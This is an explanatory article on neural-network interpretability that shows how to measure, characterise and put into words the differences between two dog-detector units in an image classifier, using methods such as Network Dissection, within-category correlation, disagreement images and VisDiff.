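# How to tell apart two detectors of the same class in a vision network

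## Why a network has several detectors for the same class

An image classifier is a program that assigns a photograph to one of a fixed set of categories, such as "beagle" or "accordion". Many classifiers are convolutional neural networks, which pass the image through a series of layers, each computing new numbers from those of the layer before. Training automatically adjusts the middle layers until the last layer gives the right category as often as possible. Researchers who look inside a trained network find components that respond to recognisable things, such as curves, fur, wheels and dog heads. Often several components respond to the same thing. InceptionV1, a 2014 classifier that researchers have studied in detail, has many that respond to dogs. If two of them have different functions, an explanation of the network that treats them as interchangeable will be wrong.

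### Units, weights and activation maps

Each component in question is a unit, also called a channel, of a convolutional layer. A unit outputs one number, its activation, for every position on a coarse grid laid over the image, and the whole grid is the unit's activation map. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) studies VGG-16, a classifier with 512 units in its last convolutional layer. Each has a 14 by 14 grid, so one photograph yields 512 maps of 196 numbers. A high number means the unit responds strongly to the image around that position. The unit's receptive field at a position is the region of the image that can affect the number there, and it is larger in later layers.

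A unit computes its activation at position $p$ from the activations $x_i$ of the preceding layer's channels:

$$a(p) = \max\Big(0,\; b + \sum_{i}\sum_{d} w_{i,d}\, x_i(p+d)\Big)$$

The $w_{i,d}$ are the input weights, one for each input channel $i$ and each relative position $d$ (one step up, one step left and so on), and $b$ is a constant. The sum is the pre-activation. The ReLU nonlinearity takes the larger of this sum and zero. With a positive weight, the earlier unit excites the later one from that relative position, and with a negative weight it inhibits it, as Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) explain in *Zoom In*, an essay on reading the weights of InceptionV1.

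The unit in this example and all the numbers in the table are invented. Three of the unit's weights matter: 2.0 on an "eye" channel one step above the unit's position, 1.5 on a "snout" channel at that position, and −1.0 on a "wheel" channel also at that position. The value of $b$ is −1.0.

| Image patch | Eye, one step above | Snout, here | Wheel, here | Pre-activation | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
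| Upright dog | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Upside-down dog | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Car | 0.2 | 0 | 0.9 | −1.5 | 0 |

The upside-down dog has the same eye and snout, but the eye is in a position where this unit has no weight for eyes. The unit's output of zero for the car doesn't show how far below zero the sum fell. A unit with no wheel weight would have had a sum of −0.6 on the same patch and also output zero.

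### How a unit gets the label "dog"

A detector is a unit whose strong responses occur mostly on one category, part or pattern. People can find detectors by looking at the images on which each unit responds most strongly, but that takes somebody's time for every unit. Network Dissection, which Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) describe in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, does the labelling automatically. It treats each unit as an attempt to outline some visual concept and scores the attempt:

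1. Run the network on a dataset in which every concept has a marked region. Zhou and colleagues assembled one with 1,197 concepts, among them colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes.
2. For each unit, find the threshold that only the top 0.5% of its activations exceed, counted over all images and positions.
3. Enlarge each activation map to the size of the image by interpolation, and keep the pixels above the threshold.
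4. Compute the overlap between those pixels and the region of every concept.
5. Give the unit the concept with the highest overlap, provided that it is greater than 0.04.

The overlap is the ratio known as intersection over union. With $M_u(x)$ for the pixels of image $x$ on which unit $u$ exceeds its threshold, and $L_c(x)$ for the pixels that show concept $c$,

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{u,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_u(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_u(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

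A snout unit and a whole-head unit can both get the label "dog". Suppose a dataset has one million pixels, 40,000 of which show dogs, and each unit's threshold is set so that its top 1% of pixels, or 10,000, exceed it. If 6,000 of the snout unit's pixels fall on dogs and the rest on foxes and bears, the union is 40,000 + 10,000 − 6,000 = 44,000 pixels, and the overlap is 6,000 / 44,000, or 0.14. If 8,000 of the head unit's pixels fall on dogs, the overlap is 8,000 / 42,000, or 0.19. Both scores exceed the 0.04 cutoff, so both units get the label "dog" if no other concept scores higher.

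In this example, even a unit that responded only to dogs could score at most 0.25, because its 10,000 pixels can cover only a quarter of the 40,000 dog pixels. A good detector can therefore have a low score. Bau and colleagues report a unit whose overlap with airplanes is only 9.0%, yet a cut-off on its peak activation separates ImageNet's two airplane classes from the other classes with 85.6% balanced accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

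The label also depends on the vocabulary. Suppose it included "snout", the snouts of all animals covered 12,000 pixels, and the snout unit exceeded its threshold on 9,000 of them. Its overlap with "snout" would be 9,000 / 13,000, or 0.69, and the two units would no longer share a label. But two snout units, one for long snouts and one for flat ones, would still share one. Zhou and colleagues list this among the biases of their method. A unit may respond to something finer than any concept in the dataset, such as the leg of a wooden stool, or to something hard to name, such as the corner of a room. The label also depends on their choice of threshold. In one of their examples, one unit is selective for paintings and another for horses, but at a looser threshold the best match for both is the colour brown.

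Zhou and colleagues measured how often people agreed with the labels on AlexNet, an older classifier. They showed raters a unit's top image patches with a phrase, and the raters voted on whether the phrase fit most of the patches. For object detectors in the last convolutional layer, raters approved descriptions written by people in 90% of votes and automatic labels in 75%. So a label is a decent first guess at what a unit responds to, but a quarter of the votes went against the automatic labels even in this layer, where the method works best.

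Units in a network often share a label. Bau and colleagues applied a later version of the method, with a threshold at the top 1% and a segmentation network in place of human annotators, to a VGG-16 trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. They scored each unit against 1,825 concepts. The 512 units of the last convolutional layer matched 93 distinct labels: 51 object classes, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. That is one label for every five or six units, though the average number of units per label is lower because some units match no concept well enough to count. "Airplane" and "head" each matched more than one unit. Zhou and colleagues observed that detectors of the same object category vary in visual appearance within a single network.

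### Why ImageNet produces so many dog units

That scene classifier had no "airplane" label in its training data, but it had labels for scenes such as "hangar" and "runway", which an airplane detector helps to recognise. Training produces detectors that help with the task, and dogs are unusually common in the task InceptionV1 was trained on.

That task is the 1,000-category benchmark drawn from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In 2012 its organisers replaced 90 of the categories with dog breeds to test finer distinctions, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014), which gives the total number of breeds as 120. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) counts 118, excluding wolves, foxes and wild dogs. The class list in Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for ImageNet* supports the lower count, with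 breeds filling every number from 151 (Chihuahua) to 268 (Mexican hairless). Almost 12% of the categories are therefore dog breeds, while only five categories are domestic cats.

A single unit that responded equally to every dog would help separate dogs from accordions, but not whippets from Italian greyhounds. With 118 breed labels to keep apart, training favours units whose responses vary between breeds, which means units for particular ears, snouts, coats and builds. *Fine-grained Categorization* (2013), which describes an entry in the 2012 competition, points out that breeds are hard to separate because different breeds, such as huskies, can look nearly the same, while dogs of one breed can look very different from each other. The variation within a breed is a reason to have more units, since a network can handle several poses and coat colours separately and then combine them.

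Retraining gives more direct evidence that the categories are responsible, because the network is the same and only the task changes. Zhou and colleagues took an AlexNet trained on scenes and continued its training on ImageNet. Of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer, 135 kept their concepts, and several of the others turned into dog detectors. When the researchers retrained from ImageNet to scenes, a unit for white dogs became a waterfall unit, and two other dog units came to respond to horses and cows, which appear in scene categories such as "pasture" and "corral". These are a few units picked as examples, without a count of dog detectors before and after retraining.

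Some dog detectors exist because the network builds other dog detectors from them. Olah and colleagues traced a circuit (a group of units and the weights between them) in which InceptionV1 processes left-facing and right-facing dog heads along two mirrored pathways. The pathways inhibit each other over three layers, and then units appear that respond to heads facing either way. Olah and colleagues remark that the network could have used a much cruder method, such as responding to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout. Because it handles the two directions separately, a search for dog-head detectors in InceptionV1 will find some for left-facing heads, some for right-facing heads and some for both.

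### What can differ between two dog detectors

The plainest difference between the two units being compared, unit A and unit B, is the part of the dog that activates them: a snout, an ear, a whole head, a body, or fur alone. Olah and colleagues warn that a detector of fur texture and a sophisticated detector of dog bodies could be highly correlated and still be importantly different features. The units can also respond to different poses, as with the heads facing left and right, or to different traits that some breeds share, such as drooping ears or a flat face.

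One dog detector may respond to a head that fills the frame, and another to a small dog in the distance. Two convolutional units seldom differ in where in the photograph they respond, because each applies the same weights everywhere and responds wherever its pattern appears. They can differ in the arrangement they respond to within the receptive field. For example, InceptionV1 has "head with neck" units that respond to the head only when it is on the correct side.

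The surroundings may contribute too. If most photographs of huskies contain snow, a unit can respond partly to the snow, and looking only at husky photographs won't show that it does.

Other differences are harder to see in pictures of dogs, no matter how many pictures are used. Units A and B may have different suppressors. For example, wheels might inhibit unit A and cat faces might inhibit unit B, even if both units respond alike to every dog. ReLU makes this difference harder to notice, since both units may output zero on a car, unit A because of a strong negative weight and unit B because nothing excites it. One of the units may also respond to something unrelated to dogs, which would make it polysemantic. Some of InceptionV1's dog detectors, for instance, also respond to cars. Later layers may also use the two units differently, so that unit A contributes to the scores of terriers and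 unit B to those of hounds. In the scene classifier, Bau and colleagues found that each unit was important to its own set of scene categories.

Some of these differences make two units members of a family, which Olah and colleagues define as a set of features in one layer that detect small variations of the same thing. Their standard example is the curve detectors of InceptionV1, each of which responds to curves in one orientation. When they gradually rotated an image that activated one detector, its response faded and the detector for the next orientation began to respond. Together, the detectors cover all orientations. Left-facing and right-facing dog heads in the same layer also fit the definition. A snout unit and a whole-head unit do not, even though both are labelled "dog", because a snout is a part of a head rather than a variation of it. Researchers group units into families by judgement,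 and some families may be only convenient groupings. The distinction is still useful because we would expect members of a family to be computed in much the same way, apart from one thing that varies, such as an angle or a direction, whereas we would expect a part and a whole to be computed differently.

### The order of work

It makes sense to first measure how far units A and B agree on a large set of images, which shows whether they differ and by how much. Comparing the photographs that activate each unit then suggests what the difference might be. Properties often occur together in photographs, as with the huskies and the snow, so the next step is to design images that separate the units or vary one property at a time. The steps after that examine the inside of the network. Receptive fields show how much of the image each unit can draw on, and input weights show which earlier units excite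 or inhibit it. Tracing paths on particular images shows which of those connections produced a given response. Interventions come last because they test a finished explanation. As Olah and colleagues put it, someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when they edit its weights.

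## Measuring whether the two units differ at all

The activations of two dog detectors will usually correlate strongly over a large, mixed set of photographs, even if the units have nothing else in common, because both are high on dogs and low on everything else. The correlation over photographs of dogs alone is a more useful measure of whether the units differ.

### Why the correlation over a whole dataset misleads

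The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. Dividing it by both standard deviations gives the correlation, which lies between −1 and 1. Let $A$ and $B$ be the outputs of the two units, let $Z$ be the group an image belongs to (dog or other), and let $m_A(Z)$ and $m_B(Z)$ be the units' averages within that group. Inside one group, the average product is

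$$E[AB \mid Z] = \mathrm{Cov}(A,B \mid Z) + m_A(Z)\,m_B(Z)$$

Averaging this over the groups and subtracting $E[A]\,E[B]$ gives the law of total covariance:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(A,B) = E\big[\mathrm{Cov}(A,B \mid Z)\big] + \mathrm{Cov}\big(m_A(Z),\, m_B(Z)\big)$$

If a share $p$ of the images are dogs, this becomes

$$\mathrm{Cov}(A,B) = p\,c_{\text{dog}} + (1-p)\,c_{\text{other}} + p(1-p)\,\Delta_A \Delta_B$$

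where $c_{\text{dog}}$ and $c_{\text{other}}$ are the covariances within each group, and $\Delta_A$ and $\Delta_B$ are the amounts by which each unit's average on dogs exceeds its average elsewhere. The last term is positive for any two units that respond more to dogs than to other things, and it contains no information about which dogs they respond to.

In an invented example, dogs make up 12% of the images. Each unit has an average pre-activation of 5 on dogs and 0 elsewhere, with a standard deviation of 2 on dogs and 0.5 elsewhere. Within each group the units are independent, so both within-group covariances are zero, and the last term is 0.12 × 0.88 × 5 × 5 = 2.64. Each unit's variance is this 2.64 plus the average within-group variance, 0.12 × 4 + 0.88 × 0.25 = 0.70, or 3.34 in total. The overall correlation is therefore 2.64 / 3.34, or 0.79, even though how strongly unit A responds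 to a particular dog doesn't help predict unit B's response to it.

Changing only the correlation among dogs hardly moves the overall figure:

| Correlation among dogs | Correlation over all images |
|---|---|
| −1 | 0.65 |
| 0 | 0.79 |
| 0.5 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 0.93 |

The overall correlation also depends on the choice of images. If 1% of the images showed dogs instead of 12%, the same two independent units would correlate at 0.46.

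A fixed cut-off on the overall correlation is therefore unreliable. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025), a study of language models, counts two neurons as redundant when their correlation exceeds 0.8. The invented pair falls just short of that, but its correlation would be 0.82 if both units averaged 5.5 on dogs instead of 5.

Comparing units by the categories they respond to has a similar weakness. In *Conceptual Content in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Sadeghi (2018) took the 100 images that most activate each unit of VGG-16, counted how many came from each ImageNet category, and correlated the counts between units. This method can tell a terrier unit from a hound unit because ImageNet has a category for each breed, but it can't tell a unit for left-facing heads from one for right-facing heads, because both occur in every breed.

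Neuroscientists split covariance in the same way. *Separating intrinsic interactions from extrinsic correlations in a network of sensory neurons* (2018) divides the covariance of two recorded cells into a stimulus part, which arises because both cells follow the stimulus, and a noise part, which remains when the experimenters repeat the same stimulus. A trained classifier normally has no such noise, since the same photograph always produces the same activations. Within the dog category, the remaining variation is from one dog photograph to another, and a difference between units A and B would show up there.

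### How to compare the units within the category

1. Collect dog photographs that were not in the training data. ImageNet's validation set has 50 photographs per category, so its 118 breeds provide 5,900.
2. Record each unit's pre-activations as well as its activations, because ReLU hides any difference below zero.
3. Pool each map into one number per photograph, such as its maximum or its average.
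4. Standardise each unit: subtract its mean over the dog photographs and divide by its standard deviation over them. The scale of a unit is arbitrary, since doubling its weights and constant and halving the weights that read from it would leave the network's output unchanged.
5. Correlate the two units over the dog photographs.
6. Regress unit B on unit A and look at the photographs with the largest residuals.
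7. Repeat the comparison position by position, without pooling.
8. Put a bootstrap interval on each correlation, and compute the same correlations for other pairs of dog units in the layer.

The correlation among dogs can also combine variation between breeds with variation within them. If both units respond more to large breeds, their average responses will rise and fall together from breed to breed. The law of total covariance, applied again with breeds as the groups, shows that this adds to their covariance across all dogs. Subtracting each unit's mean response to a breed from its responses to that breed's photographs before correlating removes this part. Both correlations are worth keeping, because the two units may share a preference for certain breeds or differ in it.

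**Residuals.** For standardised units with correlation $r$, the least-squares prediction of unit B from unit A is $rA$, and the residual is

$$e = B - rA$$

The residual has variance $1 - r^2$. Suppose, with invented numbers, that $r$ is 0.6 and that on one photograph unit A is at 2.0 and unit B at −0.5. The prediction for unit B is 1.2, so the residual is −1.7. The standard deviation of the residuals is $\sqrt{1 - 0.36}$, or 0.8, so unit B is more than two standard deviations below the prediction. If many photographs with large negative residuals show dogs in profile, unit B probably responds less to profiles than unit A does. A curve in a plot of the residuals against unit A means that unit B follows unit A nonlinearly, and the correlation understates how strongly they are related. Regressing A on B also finds the photographs on which unit A is unexpectedly high or low.

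Two units can be compared by one pooled number per image or by their responses at each position, and the two methods can give opposite answers for the same pair. *Task Relevance Is Not Local Replaceability* (Safaai, Landau and colleagues, 2026) averages each map into one number per image to relate a channel to the classification task, but treats every position as a separate data point to measure how much channels overlap. To see how the answers can differ, suppose unit A responds at one position of a 14 by 14 grid, where the eyes are, and unit B responds equally strongly one step below, where the snout is. Their maxima are equal on every photograph, so the pooled correlation is 1. The correlation by position is practically zero, because each unit is at zero where the other is active. Shifting one map by a step and correlating again would recover the match and show the offset between them.

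The contrast between dog and background can inflate correlation by position, just as the contrast between dog photographs and other photographs inflated the correlation across photographs. Both units are low on grass or sofa, which may fill most of a photograph. Using only positions on the dog avoids this.

A bootstrap interval estimates the uncertainty in the correlation between the two units. It is the range that holds the middle 95% of the correlations computed from perhaps 1,000 resamples, each made by drawing photographs at random with replacement until the sample is as large as the original. Each draw should take a photograph with all its positions, because neighbouring positions are nearly copies of each other and drawing them separately would make the interval too narrow. For two unrelated units, the interval is roughly ±0.14 with 200 photographs and ±0.03 with 5,900.

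Even a precisely estimated correlation of 0.6 between units A and B across dog images is hard to interpret without a baseline, because all dog units may respond more to a sharp, well-lit dog than to a blurred one half hidden by a fence. A layer with 20 dog units has 190 pairs, and if the typical pair also correlates at 0.6, A and B are no more alike than is typical for that layer.

### Evidence that some units are near-duplicates

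A and B could be copies of each other, and much of the early evidence for such redundancy concerns wide networks. In *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021) studied the last layer before the output. They kept a random subset of its units, set the others to zero and measured the error without retraining. In a network with 512 units in that layer, trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, about 100 random units were enough to classify the training images almost perfectly. The researchers also used linear regression to predict the whole layer from a subset, then measured how the residuals of different units correlated. Once the subset was large enough, the regression explained nearly all the variance and the residuals were almost uncorrelated. A feature missing from the subset would have left a common pattern in the residuals,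 so they concluded that the remaining differences were independent noise.

This happened only when they trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and continued until the network made no errors on its training images. None of the signs of duplication appeared on ImageNet, where their widest ResNet-50, a later type of classifier, had 8,192 units in its last layer and still misclassified about 8% of the training images. InceptionV1 learned its dog detectors from ImageNet, so the study gives little reason to expect copies among them. Also, each copy in the study was a group of units, and two groups of 100 can carry the same information even if no unit in one matches a unit in the other.

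In *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023) trained a new linear classifier on a random 20% of the last-layer units of an ImageNet ResNet-50 and came within 5% of the full layer's accuracy. Their task was CIFAR-10, which has ten categories instead of a thousand, so this finding only seems to contradict the ImageNet result. They could discard 90% of the units and still keep nine tenths of the full accuracy on CIFAR-10, but could discard only 20% when the task was to tell 102 kinds of flower apart. How redundant a layer looks depends on how fine the task's distinctions are, and dog detectors serve a task with very fine ones.

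*Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (Gu, Yang and Tresp, 2018) describes a method that passes a unit's activation backwards through the network and distributes it over the pixels. The method repeats this with the unit's input weights negated, then subtracts the second map from the first to remove the pixels that stand out for every unit. Gu, Yang and Tresp applied it to eight active units in a fully connected layer of VGG-16, using one photograph that the network classified as a toyshop. The maps for six units highlighted a lion, a gorilla, a monkey, an elephant's eye, a bird and a panda. The other two units had nearly the same map, centred on a tiger.

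Gu and colleagues then replaced the most important patch for each unit with average pixel values. The two tiger units' maps had selected the same patch, so both edits were the same and produced identical changes in all eight activations. The matching changes are therefore not independent confirmation. The example shows that two units can depend on the same part of one photograph, but not whether they would do so on other photographs, including one of a real tiger.

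In a 2026 study, Safaai and colleagues measured redundancy channel by channel. They trained ResNet-18, VGG-16 and MobileNetV2 on CIFAR-100, then looked for the smallest set of other channels in the same layer that could predict each channel almost as well as all the others together. In the layers nearest the input, one other channel was enough to predict 28–48% of channels. In the deepest layers, 67–78% of channels needed ten or more. Training spread the redundancy across more channels, and in ResNet-18 the average set grew from 3.1 channels before training to 4.3 after.

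Safaai and colleagues describe the single matches as near-duplicates, but their criterion is looser than that. A set of channels qualifies if it explains at least 95% of the variance that all the other channels explain together. If all the others together explained only 40% of a channel's variance, a single channel explaining 38% would count as its match. Safaai and colleagues also computed the correlations over all categories at once, which can inflate the values for the reason given above.

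To see how well other channels could compensate for a missing one, they removed 2,720 channels one at a time and replaced each with a linear combination of the eight most useful remaining channels. Where removal did more than trivial damage, the substitute helped in 84.3% of cases and recovered a median of 68.7% of the damage. So even eight channels usually failed to replace one completely. Dog detectors occur mostly in later layers, where these results suggest a unit is more likely to overlap partly with many others than to have an exact copy. But none of the three networks had to distinguish 118 dog breeds, as InceptionV1 does, so the percentages may not apply to it.

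### When to call the pair redundant

There is no standard cut-off for redundancy, so it's best to choose one before looking at the result. A correlation of 0.95 leaves about 10% of unit B's variance unexplained, and 0.99 leaves about 2%. If the lower end of the bootstrap interval is above the cut-off, both for pooled activations and by position, and the pair's correlation is far above the baseline for other dog units, the next step is to check the residuals for a pattern. If they don't vary with breed, pose or size, and the photographs with the largest residuals have nothing visible in common, searching more dog photographs is probably not worth the effort.

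The pair should also agree on photographs without dogs, where one unit might respond to cars or have a suppressor that the other lacks. Even if they do, the result applies only to the images tested. *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) defines two neurons as identical "on the sample" if they have the same activation pattern on every test image, whether or not they are redundant in general.

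Nor does agreement prove that the units compute their outputs in the same way. Write the pre-activations of the two units as weighted sums of the same inputs, with weight vectors $w_A$ and $w_B$, and let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of those inputs over the photographs. Then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(A,B) = w_A^{\top}\, \Sigma\, w_B$$

Two units can correlate strongly even if they share no inputs. Suppose unit A reads only a snout channel and unit B only an eye channel, and the two channels correlate at 0.95 because most photographs of dogs show both features. Units A and B will then also correlate at 0.95. Images of dogs with their snouts hidden would separate the units, but the dataset may contain very few. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey, describes the same difficulty for whole networks, which may use co-occurring features to different extents. Comparing what the units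 represent is no safer, because similar meaning might not imply similar function, as *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) cautions.

In *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022), Cui, Kumar and colleagues scrambled two copies of a trained ResNet-18 by adding separate random noise to every weight, then compared the copies' first layers on 20 photographs. Their score is high when two layers treat the same pairs of images as similar. The scrambled copies scored 0.99, higher than the 0.95 for the original network and a version trained further on a similar task. Much of the agreement came from the photographs, because images with similar pixels produce similar activations in almost any first layer. After the researchers subtracted the part that image similarity predicted, the scrambled pair's score fell to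 0.43 and the trained pair's to 0.72.

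## Comparing the images that drive each unit

The correlation between units A and B measures how far they differ, but looking at photographs can suggest what the difference is. The usual starting point is each unit's top-activating images, the 10 or 20 photographs in a large dataset that activate it most. If unit A's images mostly show spaniels and unit B's mostly show terriers, that is a useful hint, but often both sets show dogs with no obvious difference between them.

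### What the top images leave out

ImageNet's validation set has 50,000 photographs, so a unit's top 20 are 0.04% of them. A unit whose top 20 all show spaniels might respond only to spaniels, or it might respond moderately to every dog and a little more to spaniels. The moderate responses can matter more to the rest of the network because they are more common. For example, a hypothetical unit with an activation of 10 on its top 20 photographs and 3 on another 2,000 would have a total activation of 200 on the first group and 6,000 on the second. Relevance Maximization, which ranks photographs by how much the unit contributed to the network's output, has the same limitation because it also selects only the highest-ranked photographs.

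It's better to sample images from the whole range of activations. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, a study of the network's early layers, Gorton (2024) divided the range from zero to the highest observed activation into ten equal intervals and drew random photographs from each. One unit in the study responds to boundaries, with a preference for fur on one side. Gorton trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of many features, only a few of which are active at once. It appeared to split this unit's response into two features, one for boundaries in general and one for fur boundaries.

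Dog detectors may combine general and specific responses in the same way. Suppose both units respond moderately to any dog's face, but unit A responds most to faces with floppy ears and unit B to faces with prick ears. Their photographs would look alike in the middle activation intervals and differ only in the top ones. Two units could also differ only in the middle intervals, if both peak on close-ups of dogs facing the camera but only unit A responds moderately to dogs in profile.

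Adding intervals below zero, based on the pre-activations, is useful here because the photographs with the most negative values may show what suppresses each unit. The number of photographs in each interval also matters, since the top interval may contain five photographs and the lowest several thousand.

### Average response by breed

ImageNet's breed labels make it easy to average each unit's responses by breed and sort the 118 averages by ear shape, coat or size. The averages in this table are invented. Each unit's responses are standardised over all dog photographs.

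| Breed | Ears | Coat | Unit A | Unit B | A − B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irish setter | floppy | long | 0.9 | −0.6 | 1.5 |
| Cocker spaniel | floppy | long | 1.1 | −0.8 | 1.9 |
| Basenji | prick | short | −0.8 | 1.0 | −1.8 |
| French bulldog | prick | short | −0.6 | 0.8 | −1.4 |
| Beagle | floppy | short | 0.7 | −0.5 | 1.2 |
| Weimaraner | floppy | short | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.8 |
| Samoyed | prick | long | −0.5 | 0.6 | −1.1 |
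| Pomeranian | prick | long | −0.3 | 0.4 | −0.7 |

Unit A appears to prefer floppy ears and unit B prick ears, and coat length doesn't explain the difference. The setter, spaniel, basenji and bulldog aren't enough to show this, because the floppy-eared dogs among them all have long coats and the prick-eared dogs all have short ones. The other four breeds separate the two traits. A − B is negative for the Samoyed and Pomeranian, which have prick ears and long coats, and positive for the beagle and Weimaraner, which have floppy ears and short coats. If coat length were responsible, these signs would be reversed.

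The average of A − B is 1.7 for breeds with floppy ears and a long coat, 1.0 for floppy ears and a short coat, −0.9 for prick ears and a long coat, and −1.6 for prick ears and a short coat. Floppy ears add 2.6 at either coat length, and a long coat adds 0.7 with either kind of ear. The ears matter more, but coat length seems to contribute too. In the setter, spaniel, basenji and bulldog alone, the total difference is 3.3, and we can't tell from those four breeds how much of it is due to ears and how much to coat.

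A regression of A − B on several traits extends this calculation to all 118 breeds, as long as no two traits are too closely correlated. It can't adjust for traits left out of it, such as where people photograph hunting dogs. Comparing dogs of the same breed helps with this. Some Dobermanns have cropped ears that stand up and others have natural ears that hang down, but their coats and builds are much the same. If floppy ears increase unit A's response, it should respond more to the Dobermanns with natural ears.

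The averages are also uncertain. If responses within a breed have a standard deviation of 0.9, the standard error of an average over 50 photographs is $0.9/\sqrt{50}$, or 0.13. Among 118 breeds, five or six averages will be more than two standard errors from their true values by chance, so one surprising breed is weak evidence.

### Disagreement images

Disagreement images are photographs of dogs on which one unit responds strongly and the other weakly. They can reveal a difference that breed averages miss because it occurs within every breed, such as a preference for one pose. The set is similar to the photographs with large residuals from the regression of unit B on unit A, but a residual can also be large when both units respond strongly and unit B exceeds its prediction.

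One procedure for collecting and using them is:

1. Split the photographs of each breed at random into a search half and a test half.
2. In the search half, find the dogs for which unit A is in its top 10% and unit B is below its median. Then find the dogs for which the reverse is true.
3. Crop each photograph to the region where the strongly responding unit is active, and keep the full photograph beside it.
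4. Compare the two sets and write down possible differences, worded so that someone could check them without seeing any activations.
5. Ask people who don't know the activations to label the test half for each proposed trait, then check whether the trait predicts which unit responds more.

With 5,900 dog photographs, the search half has 2,950. If the units' pre-activations follow a bell-shaped distribution and correlate at 0.6, about 1% of the photographs, or 30, will meet the criterion in each direction. If the correlation were zero, about 150 would meet it in each direction.

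The comparison needs both the photographs on which unit A is high and unit B is low and the photographs on which the reverse is true. Photographs in the first set might contain something that excites unit A or something that suppresses unit B. If the first set shows floppy ears and the reverse set shows prick ears, the units probably differ in the ears they respond to. If the reverse set shows ears of every kind, floppy ears may matter to only one of the units. A set on which both units are high also helps, because a trait that is just as common there is unlikely to explain the disagreement.

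Cropping focuses attention on the relevant part of a photograph. When one unit responds strongly to an image and the other weakly, the crop for both should come from the strong unit's map, because the weak unit's map may be nearly flat and the position of its maximum then means little. A tight crop can remove something that contributed to the response, such as a collar or a second dog, which is a good reason to keep the full photograph.

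**Testing the hypothesis.** Let $c$ be 1 for a photograph with the proposed trait and 0 for one without it. Let $\rho_A$ and $\rho_B$ be its correlations with the two units over the test photographs, and $r$ the correlation between the units. If both units are standardised, the variance of $A - B$ is $2(1-r)$, and the correlation of the trait with the difference between the units is

$$\mathrm{corr}(A-B,\,c) = \frac{\rho_A - \rho_B}{\sqrt{2(1-r)}}$$

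Suppose, with invented numbers, that $r$ is 0.6. "Faces the camera" correlates at 0.5 with each unit, so it describes both fairly well but has zero correlation with the difference between them. "Has floppy ears" describes unit A less well, with a correlation of only 0.4, but it separates the two units better. Its correlation with unit B is −0.1, so its correlation with the difference is 0.5/0.89, or 0.56.

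Using separate photographs for the test matters because the search set was chosen for its disagreements, and almost any 60 photographs will have some accidental pattern. The number of hypotheses also matters, because testing 20 useless traits at a 5% significance level will let one pass on average.

### Comparing units through image embeddings

Comparing every pair of dog units in a layer by eye would take a long time. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* describes an automatic comparison that uses CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. CLIP turns an image or a piece of text into a list of numbers called an embedding, and images with similar content get similar embeddings. SemanticLens takes the photographs that most activate a unit, crops away the parts that contributed little to its response, embeds the crops and averages the embeddings.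 In the ImageNet experiments, the average had settled down by about 30 crops. The similarity of two units with averages $v_A$ and $v_B$ is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$s(A,B) = \frac{v_A \cdot v_B}{\lVert v_A\rVert\,\lVert v_B\rVert}$$

This number makes it easy to tell a dog unit from a wheel unit. Within one category, it has the same weakness as the correlation over a whole dataset, because all dog crops have a lot in common. We can write $v_A = m + d_A$ and $v_B = m + d_B$, where $m$ is the average embedding of all dog crops. In an invented example, $m$ has length 1, and $d_A$ and $d_B$ each have length 0.3 and are perpendicular to $m$.

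| How the units differ from the average dog | Cosine similarity | After subtracting $m$ |
|---|---|---|
| In opposite ways | 0.83 | −1 |
| In unrelated ways | 0.92 | 0 |
| In the same way | 1 | 1 |

A similarity of 0.9 between two dog units is therefore hard to interpret on its own. Subtracting $m$ spreads the values out. SemanticLens does something similar when it searches for units that match a description. It subtracts the similarity to an embedding of the background.

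Even then, the comparison covers only the images that activate each unit most strongly, and averaging hides how much those images vary. A unit that responds to both very long and very flat snouts might have nearly the same average as a unit for medium snouts. The result also depends on which differences CLIP encodes. If CLIP gives a picture and its mirror image almost the same embedding, a unit for left-facing heads and one for right-facing heads will have a similarity close to 1. High similarity is therefore poor evidence that two units are alike, though low similarity is a reason to examine the pair more closely.

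### Putting the difference into words

Dunlap, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language*, introduced VisDiff, which takes two sets of images and describes what is more often true of one than of the other. The two sets of disagreement images are a natural input. VisDiff works in two stages:

1. It draws 20 images from each set and captions them with a vision-language model. A language model reads the captions and proposes differences. VisDiff repeats this with several samples.
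2. CLIP scores how well every image in both sets matches each proposal. VisDiff ranks the proposals by how well these scores separate the sets and discards those whose scores don't differ significantly.

The researchers tested it on 187 pairs of sets with known differences. The hardest pairs included people doing yoga and people meditating in the mountains, and sushi with salmon and sushi with tuna. On 50 hard pairs, the top-ranked description was right 61% of the time, and one of the top five was right 80% of the time. On 50 easy pairs, such as dogs and cats in a park, the figures were 88% and 99%. A detector's preference for floppy ears would probably be about as hard to identify as the differences in the hard pairs.

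Disagreement images will also be less clean than most of these sets, since some prick-eared dogs will activate unit A for other reasons. Dunlap and colleagues tested this by swapping about 30% of the images between the sets in the hard pairs. The top description was right 49% of the time, compared with 63% in the same test without swapping.

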